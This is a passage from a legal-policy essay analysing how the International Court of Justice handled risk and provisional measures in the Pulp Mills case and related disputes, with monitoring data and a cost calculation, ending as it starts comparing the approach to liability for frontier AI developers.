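The Court's treatment of the impact study is less satisfactory. It refused to order Costa Rica to hand the study over because Nicaragua was asking for the same thing in its main claim, and an interim order would have prejudged the result. That reason is respectable, but the refusal left Nicaragua to fail for lack of evidence that a proper study might have contained. The judges could have used their ordinary powers over evidence to call for whatever technical data Costa Rica had, without deciding whether it owed Nicaragua a study. Instead, they only noted that Costa Rica had promised to file an "Environment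 Diagnostic" within days.

The final judgment of December 2015 largely supported the refusals. Brunnée explains in *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law* that the Court found Nicaragua's dredging carried no risk serious enough to require an impact assessment. Costa Rica's road did require one, and Costa Rica had broken the law by not carrying it out. But Nicaragua had not proved significant harm, so the Court found no breach of the duty to prevent it. The pulp mill case had also ended with a breach of procedure and no proven damage.

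Several judges disliked this separation. Brunnée reports that Judge Donoghue thought a state could be responsible for careless planning even if no material damage followed. Judge ad hoc Dugard worried that a state could skip the assessment, wait to see whether anything went wrong, and then argue that there had never been a risk to assess. He was right that states would have an incentive to do this. The duty to assess a project has to depend on what a careful government could have foreseen, or it will do little for neighbours when they most need information.

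### The 2025 climate opinion

On 23 July 2025 the Court gave the United Nations General Assembly an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change and the consequences if they fail to do it. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), it was the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the Court's history. The Assembly's question, reprinted with the opinion in United Nations (2025), also covered the effects on future generations.

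According to UNRIC's *Climate*, a summary by the United Nations information centre for western Europe, the Court's opinion was that states may not use a lack of "absolute scientific certainty" as an excuse for inaction. The duty to prevent harm to the climate is part of customary law, so it binds even states that have joined none of the climate treaties. In ASIL's account, states that have joined the Paris Agreement must act with due diligence, or proper care, in the measures they take, according to their responsibilities and capabilities. A state can breach this duty through carelessness, but can meet it even if some harm occurs.

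This brings the Court closer to the position that the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea took in 2011, when it held that precaution is part of due diligence. The chamber said that a state has not taken proper care if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks" when the evidence about an activity is insufficient. Brunnée noted that the Court did not take up this idea in its 2015 judgment, and suggested that the judges may have been unable to agree on it.

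The climate opinion does not conflict with the 2010 ruling on the burden of proof, which concerns what a government must prove when it sues a neighbour. The opinion concerns a government's duties when it is unsure about a danger, so a state could be bound to take precautions against a risk that its neighbour could not yet prove in court.

Irreversible harm is also distinct from irreparable prejudice, which concerns legal rights rather than nature. The Court has said since 1997 that states must be vigilant in preventing environmental damage because it is often irreversible. Irreversible harm and irreparable prejudice often occur together, as they would have if the San Juan River had changed course. But a state that asks the Court to halt a project must still link the lasting damage it fears to that project and to the period before judgment. That link would be very hard to establish for climate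 change, where the harm comes from many sources over decades.

The opinion may still help objecting states. They should find it easier to present a right to protection from environmental harm as plausible, and they have a stronger argument that a builder's government acted carelessly. The opinion did not lower the threshold for provisional measures, which the court was not asked to consider.

### Signs of a stricter test

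Beamguard, in *Provisional Measures at the Crossroads*, finds that since 2016 the Court has gradually required more before it accepts a right as plausible. It now considers the facts and the other side's defences as well as the legal basis of the claim, which moves the test towards whether a violation of the right is likely. Beamguard also finds that the Court has never set a clear standard of evidence for urgency and that it applies its conditions unevenly. It refused Equatorial Guinea's request against France after considering only plausibility, and refused requests by Nicaragua against Germany and by Mexico against Ecuador after considering only risk and urgency.

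Beamguard wants the Court to adopt the stricter approach formally. Under a test that Judge Bhandari has proposed, a state would have to show both that the treaty supports the right it claims and that a violation is plausible on the facts. Beamguard's main example is Ukraine's case against Russia, in which the Court ordered measures in 2022 and later found that two of Ukraine's core claims fell outside its jurisdiction. The example does not quite fit the proposal, because an error about jurisdiction calls for a closer look at jurisdiction, and requiring more factual evidence would not have prevented it.

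The proposal would make it harder to stop a project in environmental cases. A state objecting to a plant that has not opened can usually show from the treaty that it has a right, but the builder has most of the facts about a possible violation. If the Court asks for more facts at this stage, it should also use its powers to obtain them.

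## Whether the feared harm occurred

Uruguay authorized the Orion mill to start on 8 November 2007, so by its 2010 judgment the Court could compare Argentina's fears with measurements. In 2009 the mill made about 1.08 million tonnes of pulp, slightly more than its design capacity.

### Who took the measurements

Argentina hired scientists from two national universities, who sampled ten sites between November 2007 and April 2009. Only three were near the mill, and another three were in a bay and a lagoon that the scientists considered fairly separate from the river. On the Uruguayan side, DINAMA sampled 16 sites. Botnia sampled four and tested its own effluent, and Uruguay's state water company, OSE, tested the river where Fray Bentos draws its drinking water.

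To detect a change, the scientists also needed data from before the mill opened. Uruguay said that DINAMA began 15 months of baseline sampling in August 2006, a month after the Court refused to stop construction, and that CARU had almost 15 years of more general data. Argentina called Uruguay's baseline data inadequate but did not deny using it.

The International Court of Justice said it would rely mainly on the data and less on the experts' conflicting interpretations. This worked well for deciding whether a reading exceeded a limit, but less well for resolving the governments' disagreements about the source of a pollutant that was clearly in the river.

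### The Court's findings on each pollutant

The mill's effluent exceeded Uruguay's limits for three substances, each on a single day. The most notable was AOX, a measure of chlorinated organic compounds, which reached 13 milligrams per litre on 9 January 2008 against a limit of 6. The permit allowed Botnia to average its readings over a year, and the Court saw no convincing evidence of a lasting problem.

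Argentina claimed that dissolved oxygen in the river had fallen to an average of 3.8 milligrams per litre, below CARU's minimum of 5.6. But it had taken the figure from OSE's readings of *oxidabilidad*. Uruguay explained that this measures the water's demand for oxygen, so a low reading is good. DINAMA's average for dissolved oxygen was 9.4, and Argentina's own scientists had described oxygen levels as normal for the river.

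Phosphorus feeds algae, and the river already exceeded Uruguay's limit of 0.025 milligrams per litre for water used for drinking or bathing. The mill's effluent averaged 0.59 milligrams per litre in 2008, below the effluent limit of 5. According to figures that Argentina did not dispute, the mill released about 15 tonnes of phosphorus that year, less than 0.1 per cent of the 19,000 tonnes entering the river from all sources. The Court called the mill's share insignificant.

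A small share is a weak excuse by itself, because many small sources can overload a river. DINAMA wrote in 2005 that it should not authorize even a small increase in a pollutant already at a critical level unless the company compensated for it. Botnia and OSE agreed in April 2008 to treat sewage from Fray Bentos. The Court took this agreement into account, but cited no measurement of how much phosphorus had been removed as a result.

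CARU's limit for phenolic substances is 0.001 milligrams per litre. Argentina said that concentrations had not exceeded the limit before the mill opened and had since tripled on average. However, the International Finance Corporation's 2006 impact study had found that concentrations often exceeded the limit before the mill existed and were highest on the Argentine side. DINAMA's 2009 readings ranged from 0.0005 to 0.012 milligrams per litre and were mostly below the limit. The Court found too little evidence to blame the mill for any increase.

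Argentina's best evidence concerned nonylphenols, compounds that come from certain industrial detergents. Its scientists took 46 measurements in the water and found the highest levels just off and downstream of the mill and in a sample of algae. They also reported rising levels in the sediment and, in the same area, deformed rotifers (microscopic animals), clams that had lost fat and fish with hormonal changes. Uruguay answered with sworn statements from Botnia officials that the mill had never used such detergents. The Court found no clear evidence linking the nonylphenols to the mill.

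Given where the nonylphenols were found, the Court needed better evidence than statements from the company under suspicion. Court-appointed experts could have tested the effluent and checked the mill's purchasing records.

**Dioxins and furans.** Dioxins had been among Argentina's most serious concerns in 2006, but it did not allege that the mill had broken any limit for these compounds. It pointed to rising levels in sediment and to a high reading in one sábalo, a bottom-feeding fish, though a single fish is very little evidence. Uruguay replied that the species migrates long distances, that other factories operated along the river, and that levels in the effluent were not measurably higher than those in the river before the mill started up. The Court again found no clear evidence of a link to the mill.

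### The algal bloom of February 2009

On 4 February 2009 a bloom of blue-green algae spread along the river. Argentina said nutrients from the mill had caused it, citing satellite images and substances from the effluent found in the algae. Uruguay said the bloom could have started far upstream, and that the most likely cause was extra sewage from visitors to the carnival in Gualeguaychú.

Both governments agreed that nutrient levels had been high before and after the algal bloom, that warm, slow or reversing water encourages algae, and that the bloom soon disappeared. The Court found only that Argentina had not proved that the mill caused the bloom. It did not accept Uruguay's explanation or propose its own. DINAMA had reported in 2005 that blooms were already becoming more frequent and intense, so one bloom after start-up does not suggest that the mill changed much.

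### No breach proved and no harm

The Court found "no conclusive evidence" that the mill had harmed the river's water, living resources or ecological balance, or that Uruguay had failed to take proper care. Argentina, which bore the burden of proof, had therefore not proved its case, but the Court did not find that the mill was harmless.

The Court also left some possible harms undecided. It held that the 1975 Statute did not cover noise, bad smells or the mill's appearance. It could consider air pollution that settled in the river, but found no clear evidence of any. It rejected Argentina's claim for losses in tourism and farming because Uruguay had not breached its substantive obligations, so it did not have to decide whether those losses had occurred. For example, a hotel in Gualeguaychú might have lost guests who disliked the smell or feared the water even if every discharge was lawful.

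Still, the lack of proof is informative. Argentina had a strong reason to look for damage and had hired scientists to do so. They could easily have missed a slow build-up of chemicals, but they would probably have noticed a collapse in fish stocks.

### The reviews for the International Finance Corporation

The IFC required one review before the mill opened and three afterwards. EcoMetrix, a Canadian consultancy, wrote all four. It had also written the final impact study of 2006, so it was checking its own predictions. It relied on data from the company, DINAMA, OSE and other laboratories, and had no Argentine data for the years of operation.

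The last review, EcoMetrix's *Environmental Performance Review 2009 Monitoring Year* (2010), found that the effluent met its limits for phosphorus, nitrogen, AOX, metals and dioxins. Organic matter exceeded its limit on four days in June 2009, and faecal bacteria exceeded theirs on four days during the year. Near the outfall, two surveys found small increases in AOX and water conductivity that might have come from the mill. Fish health had not changed since start-up. Sediment in Yaguareté Bay, close to the mill, resembled sediment upstream, which partly answers the Hatfield Report's concern about effluent accumulating in a nearby bay, though two years is a short time for chemicals to build up.

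The clearest effect on Argentina was a bad smell that people in Gualeguaychú noticed on 26 January 2009. EcoMetrix traced it to a malfunction at the mill. The 2006 study had predicted occasional smells nearer the mill but had not explicitly predicted any in Gualeguaychú.

Public summaries of these reviews were more reassuring than the data. A company release, GlobeNewswire's *Six-month environmental performance review shows that Fray Bentos mill performs to standards* (2008), described the mill as "well within the limits" of its permits, but the six months it covered included the day when AOX reached more than twice its limit. CAO's *Uruguay*, a case summary from the World Bank Group's complaints office, describes a complaint from the Gualeguaychú residents' assembly about the credibility of the monitoring.

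Matta (2009), in *Botnia Fray Bentos and the environment of Uruguay River basin*, made the most detailed attack on the reviews. Matta, a chemical engineer, had belonged to Argentina's delegation at the June 2006 hearings. He reasonably criticized EcoMetrix for reporting only one dioxin compound in the effluent, although the World Health Organization recommended measuring the seven most toxic, and for changing its method of calculating furans between reports, which made the concentration appear to fall tenfold.

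His main calculation is much weaker. He wrote that the mill had discharged more than 6,200 tonnes of toxic compounds into the river in 2008, but about 5,800 tonnes of this is oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen needed to break down the waste. Oxygen demand does burden a river, but it does not measure the weight of toxic compounds, and he added together two overlapping measures of it. He predicted serious and irreversible damage to wildlife and human health "within a few years". Later monitoring has not confirmed this, though it has mostly covered water and effluent and has not included people's health.

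### Joint monitoring and the 2013 quarrel

In August 2010 the two governments agreed to monitor the mill together through a scientific committee within CARU. Its early members included Eugenio Lorenzo, who had advised Uruguay in the case, and Esteban Lyons and Juan Carlos Colombo, who had advised Argentina. Results that advisers from both sides accepted are more credible than those either government had produced alone.

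Visits began in June 2011. CARU's *Monitoreo conjunto en la Planta Orión (UPM-ex Botnia)* (2016) describes how they worked. CARU arranged each visit with DINAMA in advance. DINAMA staff took duplicate samples at the outlet while the committee watched. Accredited Canadian laboratories analysed most of the committee's set. The committee discarded some early results because two sets of laboratories had reported inconsistent figures.

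The committee visited about once a month, usually in the early afternoon, so it could easily miss a short spill, and the company knew roughly when to expect visitors. The committee also soon stopped testing whether the effluent was toxic to living things, because samples did not keep long enough to reach Canada.

The committee had published no joint results when Uruguay allowed higher output in 2013. UPM, the Finnish company that now owned the mill, could make up to 1,204,375 tonnes of pulp a year if it began installing systems to limit phosphorus to an average of 0.06 tonnes a day and cool the effluent to 30°C. Argentina's foreign minister, Héctor Timerman, asked Uruguay to withdraw the permit and released the measurements. According to Notife's *La confirmación sobre Botnia*, the committee's two Argentine members had concluded that the mill was polluting the river with phosphorus and phenols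 and harming it with hot effluent.

Each government accused the other of obstruction. Julio María Sanguinetti, a former Uruguayan president, said that Argentina was blocking publication of results that showed no excessive pollution (El Cronista, *Sanguinetti la Argentina impide que se publiquen resultados de estudios*). In 2016 the two delegations finally agreed on a summary of more than 30,000 results (CARU 2016).

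Much of the 2013 dispute can be checked against CARU's *Informe de incumplimientos normativos reportados en el monitoreo de los efluentes* (2025), a list the committee compiled. It covers 122 visits from June 2011 to December 2021 and records 12 breaches of effluent standards and 10 daily loads above the monthly limits.

| Measurement | Limit | Results outside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Oils and greases | 50 mg/L | 197 (January 2014), 77 (August 2020), 57 (December 2020) |
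| Chromium | 1 mg/L | 220 (August 2017) |
| Settleable solids | 1 ml/L | 9 (August 2017) |
| Temperature | 30°C | 38.5 (February 2015), 37.4 (April 2015) |
| Fibres | None allowed | Present once, in December 2018 |
| Solids large enough for a 10 mm screen to catch | None allowed | Present in February 2018, February 2019 and September 2020 |
| pH of water from a rainwater pond | 6 to 9 | 10.7 (November 2011) |
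| Phosphorus load | 0.074 tonnes a day | 0.079 to 0.11, on eight days |
| Load of organic matter (as oxygen demand) | 2.6 tonnes a day | 2.63 (October 2013), 3.03 (April 2017) |

The load limits are monthly averages, and the committee had only one day's reading for each month, so those ten results suggest breaches but don't prove them. The chromium figure is 220 times the limit and may be a mistake. A reading of 220 micrograms would be well within the limit, and CARU used micrograms for chromium in the nearby Gualeguaychú river. However, settleable solids were also far too high that day, so something may have gone wrong at the mill.

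The list gives limited support to the Argentine scientists. It shows one high phosphorus load by the end of 2013 and no phenol breach in the whole decade. Seven more high phosphorus loads followed between 2014 and 2019, so the scientists' concern about phosphorus was reasonable, even though the mill's share of the river's total remained tiny. They were also right to worry about heat, since both temperature readings in early 2015 exceeded even the older limit of 37°C. The committee found the new cooling towers working in July 2015 and recorded no further temperature breach up to 2021.

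At the mouth of the Gualeguaychú, on the Argentine side, the committee found 505 breaches over the same 122 visits. This was about 40 times the number found in the effluent, but the two counts are not directly comparable because the committee judged the river by the much stricter standards for drinking water and recreation. For chromium, the river's limit was one-twentieth of the mill's. The results still confirm that the area had other sources of pollution, including farm herbicides and petroleum, which made it hard to blame the mill for pollutants found in the water.

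### The latest results

The committee publishes its results years after sampling. *Monitoreo en el río Uruguay en la zona de influencia* (González, Juárez and colleagues, 2024) covers river samples from 2019. The latest effluent results, in CARU's *Monitoreo conjunto en la Planta Orion (UPM-ex Botnia)* (2026), are from 2023. The committee measured 117 properties of the effluent on 12 visits and found one daily load above its monthly limit, for phosphorus in April. The annual averages complied.

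The committee disagreed about toxicity and was testing for it again. A laboratory put young water fleas in samples of the effluent for 48 hours. From January to October, none died in undiluted effluent. In November, 23 per cent died in the first full test and 47 per cent in a repeat, compared with about 6 per cent in clean water. In December, the figures were 17 and 40 per cent. A different test, using bacteria, found no toxicity in any month.

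Three members concluded that the effluent had been toxic in both months, which CARU's rules forbid. Lorenzo disagreed because the rules define effluent as acutely toxic if it kills half the animals, and undiluted effluent had never killed that many. Oddly, some diluted samples in November killed about 60 per cent of the fleas, more than the undiluted effluent did. The test may have been unreliable, but the laboratory thought that something in the samples was affecting the fleas. The committee probably did not split by country, because it had four members and, if each country still appointed two, at least one Uruguayan appointee voted against Lorenzo.

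The river dilutes the effluent, so two bad months do not show that its wildlife suffered. *Comunidad de peces*, a study for UPM, found no fall in the number, total weight or variety of fish near the outfall between start-up and late 2022. UPM has an interest in that result, and counting fish would not reveal subtler effects on their health.

In October 2026 UPM was also seeking to raise the mill's output from 1.3 to 1.5 million tonnes a year, and a senior Uruguayan official said that the company needed no new environmental permit because the mill would stay within its existing ones, according to Ámbito's *UPM fuerza la máquina en Fray Bentos y busca 200.000 toneladas más*. The mill would then be 50 percent larger than originally designed, which makes past results a less certain guide to its future effects.

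### Judging the refusal by its results

In 2006 the Hatfield experts called predictions of catastrophe unreasonable, and nothing published since has proved them wrong. The mill has occasionally broken limits, but nobody has shown that it did lasting damage to the river.

We cannot tell from this record whether the Court was right to refuse a halt. Argentina had asked it to stop two mills, and only one opened beside the river. The dispute may also have made that mill cleaner by putting pressure on Uruguay and the company to control it carefully. Dangerous projects also often turn out well. In the earlier fishery example, the judges were 60 per cent confident that the chance of disaster was 15 per cent rather than 1 per cent. If no disaster followed, their confidence in the higher figure should fall only to about 56 per cent.

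They would have learned much more from a disaster, which would have raised that confidence to about 96 per cent. But a disaster would not have proved the refusal wrong either, because the judges had to decide based on what Argentina could show them in July 2006.

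## Whether Uruguay really bore the risk of building

After the International Court of Justice (2006) refused to halt construction of the mills, Uruguay bore the legal risk of losing the case, and people on both banks bore the physical risk of pollution. Much of the financial risk fell on Botnia and its lenders, because Botnia owned the mill that a judgment might require to be torn down. Argentina's protection therefore depended on what Uruguay would have to do if it lost, and in April 2010 Uruguay lost part of the case.

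### What Uruguay did wrong

The International Court of Justice found by 13 votes to 1 that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations. Only Judge ad hoc Torres Bernárdez, whom Uruguay had chosen, disagreed. The Court also found by 11 votes to 3 that Uruguay had not breached its substantive obligations, with Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma and Judge ad hoc Vinuesa voting against.

Uruguay first breached its procedural obligations by failing to inform CARU before authorizing the mills. Uruguay replied that the companies had told CARU about their plans, ENCE in July 2002 and Botnia by April 2004. The Court held that the duty to inform belongs to the state and that information from the companies did not fulfill it.

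Uruguay also failed to notify Argentina in time. It sent the impact study for the CMB mill 18 days after authorizing the mill, and began sending the Orion file about six months after authorizing that mill. It sent neither through CARU. Uruguay had followed its own environmental law, which let the ministry authorize a project before notifying Argentina, but a state may not use its domestic law to excuse a breach of a treaty.

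In 2006 Uruguay had relied heavily on the foreign ministers' understanding of March 2004. The Court accepted that the understanding was binding and that two states can agree to depart from a treaty's procedure for a particular project. But Uruguay had never sent CARU the information it promised in the understanding, and the understanding in any case covered only the CMB mill.

The third breach was building during the negotiations. Uruguay conceded that a state must generally not build while talks continue, but said it could do preparatory work. By the end of August 2005 it had authorized Botnia to clear the site, build a port and lay concrete foundations. The Court treated all this as construction. It concluded that Uruguay had "disregarded the whole of the co-operation mechanism".

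### A ban that ended in February 2006

The judges found no basis in the 1975 Statute for the "no construction" obligation that Argentina said lasted until the Court ruled. Article 9 forbids building only while the treaty's procedure is under way, and Article 12 allows a state to go to the Court but does not require it to. The Court could settle disputes about the treaty, but the two states had not given it the power to authorize factories.

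Once negotiations had failed, a state could therefore "proceed with construction at its own risk", a phrase the Court had not used in 2006. The ban on construction ended on 3 February 2006, when Argentina joined Uruguay in declaring the talks a failure. On this reading, when Argentina went to court three months later, the treaty's procedure no longer prohibited any of the construction it asked the Court to stop.

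The ruling fits the text of the treaty, but it gives states that want to build a bad incentive. A state that follows every step may have to wait about 390 days before it can build over an objection. Argentina instead got 180 days of talks, during which Uruguay was still handing over the Orion file and Botnia was already working on the site. Yet the Court counted the procedure as finished when the talks failed. A stricter rule would have kept the ban on construction in force until Argentina had received the full documents and had 180 days to study them.

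Two judges thought the ban on building should have lasted longer. Vinuesa rejected the Court's finding that the duty not to build lapsed when the two governments failed to agree. According to Payne (2011), Judge Skotnikov thought that Uruguay legally had to either abandon the project or take the dispute to the Court. Skotnikov's reading would at least make the builder start the lawsuit. But this lawsuit took almost four years, so even a weak objection could have delayed a mill for that long. Uruguay exaggerated when it called such a rule a veto, though the delay might have had the same effect on an investor.

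### A declaration and no dismantling

Argentina asked the Court to make Uruguay restore the situation that existed before the breaches, which meant dismantling the Orion mill. Such restitution is the first remedy in the law of state responsibility. If restitution is materially impossible or would impose a burden "out of all proportion" to its benefit, a state may instead pay compensation or give satisfaction, such as a formal acknowledgement of the wrong.

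The two governments disagreed about when to measure that burden. Argentina said the latest possible date was May 2006, when it filed the case, because from then on Uruguay knew what it was risking. It quoted Uruguay's statement at the 2006 hearings that it would assume the risk of having to dismantle the mills. Uruguay said the right date was the day of the judgment. The choice mattered because Botnia had completed about an eighth of the work when Argentina sued and had been making pulp for more than two years when the Court ruled.

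Argentina had the better argument. If the Court measures the burden of dismantling as of the day of judgment, a builder can make that burden disproportionate by spending money quickly. That is hard to reconcile with the principle, which the Court had applied in the Great Belt case, that a state cannot improve its legal position by what it does while a case is pending.

The Court did not choose between the two dates. It held that a remedy must suit the injury and the kind of wrong that caused it. Uruguay had been free to build since February 2006, and the mill had broken no substantive obligation, so dismantling it was not an appropriate remedy for the earlier procedural breaches. For the same reasons, the Court refused to award compensation for losses in tourism and farming. It also refused to order guarantees that Uruguay would follow the procedure next time, because it presumes that states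 act in good faith. The Court held that its declaration of breach was sufficient satisfaction, as it confirmed in its press release.

The Court rejected Argentina's remaining claims unanimously. The three judges who had voted against clearing Uruguay of the substantive breaches joined this vote, including the one Argentina had chosen. No judge voted for dismantling the mill, but because a single vote covered several requests, it does not show what each judge thought about that remedy.

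Uruguay did not have to pay compensation or dismantle the mill. It had to keep monitoring the mill, but it would have had to do that anyway.

### Was the mill a fait accompli after all?

In 2006 the Court had said that building the mills would not create a fait accompli. Al-Khasawneh and Simma disputed this in their joint dissent from the 2010 judgment (International Court of Justice, 2010), writing that proper consultation might have led to a better site and that without it the result was "obviously no different from a fait accompli". Fromageau, in *Sustainable Development, Environmental Impact Assessments and the Obligation to Consult*, notes that, like them, Vinuesa criticized the majority for separating procedure from substance.

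Uruguay answered that tearing down a working mill over missed notifications would create a "striking disproportion" between the wrong and the remedy. Most people would probably agree, since the mill employed people and had caused no proven damage, and Argentina would have gained little from its demolition except a new round of talks about the site.

The dissenters are correct about Argentina's right to be consulted. In 2006 the Court said it was not convinced that a judgment would come too late to remedy a procedural breach. The remedy was only a declaration in the judgment that the breach had occurred, and Argentina never regained its chance to argue about the site. Even a halt as late as July 2006 would have preserved more of that chance than the declaration did.

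The objection is much weaker for pollution. The Court refused to order dismantling partly because it had found no substantive breach. If Argentina had proved serious pollution, the judges would have had to consider stronger remedies, and Uruguay itself had told them that they could order extra protective measures or compensation. Uruguay therefore took a real legal risk on pollution, even though its loss on procedure had almost no consequences.

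Bekker had foreseen this in February 2007. He listed a declaration of breach alone first among the possible outcomes and thought the Court was unlikely to order a remedy whose burden was out of all proportion to the injury. He also doubted that an extreme remedy could be enforced. The winning state would have to persuade the United Nations Security Council, where five members have a veto, to impose mandatory sanctions, and the Council had never done so to enforce a judgment of the Court. Uruguay's lawyers could make the same prediction, so the threat of dismantling probably did little to slow the work.

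### The dam that stayed on the Danube

The Court had ruled once before in a dispute over finished works. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams, locks and power plants on the Danube, mainly at Gabčíkovo in what is now Slovakia and at Nagymaros in Hungary. Hungary suspended its work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and later abandoned it, citing dangers to drinking water and wildlife.

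By then Czechoslovakia had nearly finished its own part. In November 1991 it began building a substitute called Variant C, a dam at Čunovo, where both banks were on its territory. It closed the river in October 1992 and diverted 80 to 90 per cent of the water into the canal that fed its power plant.

In September 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled, in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)*, that both states had broken the law. Hungary had no right to stop work, because uncertainty about ecological damage, however serious, did not by itself prove a grave and imminent peril. The Court held, by 9 votes to 6, that Czechoslovakia had been entitled to build the Variant C dam, because it could still have abandoned the works if the two governments had reached agreement. But it also held, by 10 votes to 5, that Czechoslovakia had not been entitled to put the dam into operation,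 because doing so deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

The Court left the dam in place. The power plant had been running for nearly five years, and the Court said ordering demolition would be "altogether out of touch with reality" if the existing structures could serve the treaty's purposes. It added that a ruling that would have been correct in 1992 could be a miscarriage of justice in 1997. This supports Uruguay's view that judges should rule on the facts as they stand at the time of the decision.

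Gabčíkovo is stronger evidence than the pulp mill case that finished works tend to survive, because the builder in Gabčíkovo had broken a substantive rule by running the dam. But it is less discouraging for objecting states than this suggests, because Hungary had broken the treaty first and its case did not depend on demolition. It had asked for the return of its water and joint control of the installations "maintained as they are now".

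Hungary also obtained more than Argentina did. Unless the two governments agreed otherwise, they had to run the dam jointly, and Slovakia owed compensation for the diverted water. But Hungary owed compensation too, and the Court suggested that the two sides cancel their claims. Hungary also had to pay part of the building and running costs to share in the benefits. Still, the case shows that a court can leave a structure standing and change who controls it. In the pulp mill case, a comparable order might have given CARU a say over Orion's permits, but Argentina did not ask for one.

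### The request that Argentina never made

The Court's 2006 refusal left Argentina free to make a new request based on new facts. The Court's history of the proceedings lists every request for provisional measures, and Argentina's only request was in May 2006.

In its first written pleading, due in January 2007, Argentina reserved the right to change its claims if Uruguay let Orion open before the end of the case. It later added the start-up to the acts it wanted the Court to condemn, but it never asked the judges to prevent the start-up. In September 2007, about eight weeks before the mill opened, the Court authorized, with both governments' agreement, a second round of written arguments that ran until July 2008. Argentina had therefore accepted a timetable under which the mill would run for many months before anyone argued the merits in court.

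Argentina did not have to explain its choice. It may have expected to lose again, with good reason, since the International Finance Corporation's final study had favoured the mill and the Hatfield experts had endorsed it. A second refusal would also have made the final case look weaker.

This makes the safeguard hard to judge, because no one brought the Court new evidence and so no one can say that it would have ignored it. But the Court had taken ten weeks to decide the first request, and the mill began operating on 9 November 2007, the day after Uruguay authorized the start-up. A second request could have prevented the start only if Argentina had made it well before that authorization.

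### When a halt would have paid for itself

A rough calculation can show how likely dismantling had to be for a halt to make financial sense. It treats Uruguay and the companies as one party and leaves out damage to the river for now.

A halt from July 2006 to April 2010 would have lasted 3.75 years. Uruguay claimed the two working mills would be worth $350 million a year. At that rate, the delay would have cost about $1.3 billion. LatinFinance (2006) put the cost of the project at $1.7 billion. If the builders had spent about 12 per cent of that, in line with progress on Orion, they still had about $1.5 billion to spend.

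If the Court eventually allows the mills, a halt has wasted the cost of the delay, *D*. If it orders them dismantled, a halt has saved the money not yet spent, *K*. Where *p* is the probability of dismantling, a halt pays when

*p* × *K* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, which is the same as *p* > *D* / (*D* + *K*).

With these figures, dismantling had to be at least 47 per cent likely.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

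- The $350 million is economic impact, as claimed by a government in court, and not profit. It includes wages and purchases, some of which would have occurred elsewhere in the economy. If only a third of it was a real gain, the threshold falls to 23 per cent.
- Delayed income is not all lost. If the mills would run for 40 years whenever they opened, then at 5 per cent interest the delay costs about $1.0 billion, and the threshold is 40 per cent.
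- Working mills would have brought in almost $0.9 billion between November 2007 and the judgment, and Uruguay would have kept that even if it then had to dismantle them. Including this income raises the threshold to 67 per cent.
- The calculation assumes that the projects would survive a halt. If Uruguay was right that they would collapse, a halt would have cost far more. The cost of demolition, also left out, works in the other direction.

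Any reader of Bekker's article would have put the chance of dismantling well below even the lowest of these thresholds, so in purely financial terms Uruguay was right to keep building.

Including damage to the river changes the calculation only if the expected damage is large. If the chance of dismantling was 5 per cent, a halt would have cost about $1.2 billion more on average than it saved, so it would have had to prevent at least that much expected damage before the judgment. A 10 per cent chance of $12 billion in damage would have been enough, but Argentina's evidence in 2006 did not support anything on that scale. The calculation also leaves out the right to be consulted, which was Argentina's stronger argument.

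The threat of dismantling also deters the builder less as construction advances, because stopping would not recover money already spent. The next table repeats the first calculation at three dates, applying Orion's progress to the whole $1.7 billion.

| Date | Share built | Still to spend | Cost of waiting until April 2010 | Chance of dismantling at which stopping pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2006 | 12% | $1.5 billion | $1.3 billion | 47% |
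| January 2007 | 70% | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | 69% |
| November 2007 | 100% | Nothing | $0.9 billion | None |

In six months the threshold rose from under a half to more than two-thirds. By the time the mill was ready to open, no threat of dismantling could make waiting worthwhile, leaving aside the cost of demolition. Meanwhile the actual chance of dismantling was probably falling, since judges are more reluctant to destroy a working mill than to stop work on a building site. A warning about risk is therefore most useful at the very start of construction. The Court could keep the warning effective for longer by announcing that it will measure disproportion from the day the case begins.

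### When a builder can be left to bear the risk

Letting a builder proceed at its own risk is a reasonable alternative to halting construction if five conditions are met. The Orion mill met some of them better than others.

1. **The harm begins only after a later step that outsiders can see.** A half-built mill discharges no effluent, and Variant C took no water from Hungary until Czechoslovakia closed the river. Outsiders also need enough warning to act. Czechoslovakia announced the closure more than two months ahead. Everyone knew roughly when Orion would open, but the final permit came only a day before.

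2. **Someone can undo the harm or pay for it.** A company can clean up some spills, and money can replace a lost fishing season or a hotel's lost bookings. Neither works well for a poison that stays in the mud for decades. Nor did either happen for the lost consultation, which the Court neither restored nor priced.

3. **The builder can pay, and someone can make it pay.** If $350 million was 2 per cent of Uruguay's gross domestic product, its whole economy produced about $17.5 billion a year. Uruguay could have compensated Gualeguaychú for bad seasons, but not for a disaster costing several times its national income. A builder that cannot pay for the worst outcome has less reason to avoid it.

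4. **Someone independent measures the effects from the start.** Orion ran for about three and a half years before joint monitoring visits began. Uruguay had offered such monitoring in June 2006, and the Court could have made the offer binding at very little cost to anyone.

5. **Someone can still order a stop, and quickly enough.** The Court kept this power throughout, but needed ten weeks to use it and depended on Argentina to ask. It also has to be willing to shut a finished plant, which is harder than pausing a building site.

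The second condition is the most important because it determines how much the others matter. When money can repair the damage, a slow court and patchy monitoring may be tolerable, since the neighbour can collect compensation later. When money can't repair it, the builder's promise to bear the risk does little for the people downstream, who depend on somebody noticing the danger and stopping the plant before it opens.

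## The case for letting AI developers proceed at their own risk

The Court's approach to the Orion mill has a rough counterpart in artificial intelligence. A company may train an AI model and release it unless somebody shows that serious harm is imminent. If harm follows, the company pays damages or fines, or withdraws the model.

The United States already comes close to this rule for the most advanced systems, which the industry calls frontier AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes tort liability, which lets injured people sue those who wrongfully harmed them, as the country's default way of governing the development of these systems. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* gives the example of Garcia, whose son used a chatbot. Nobody had to approve the chatbot beforehand, but she later sued, arguing that its humanlike design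 and lack of safeguards had contributed to his deteriorating mental health.

### Where the comparison is loose

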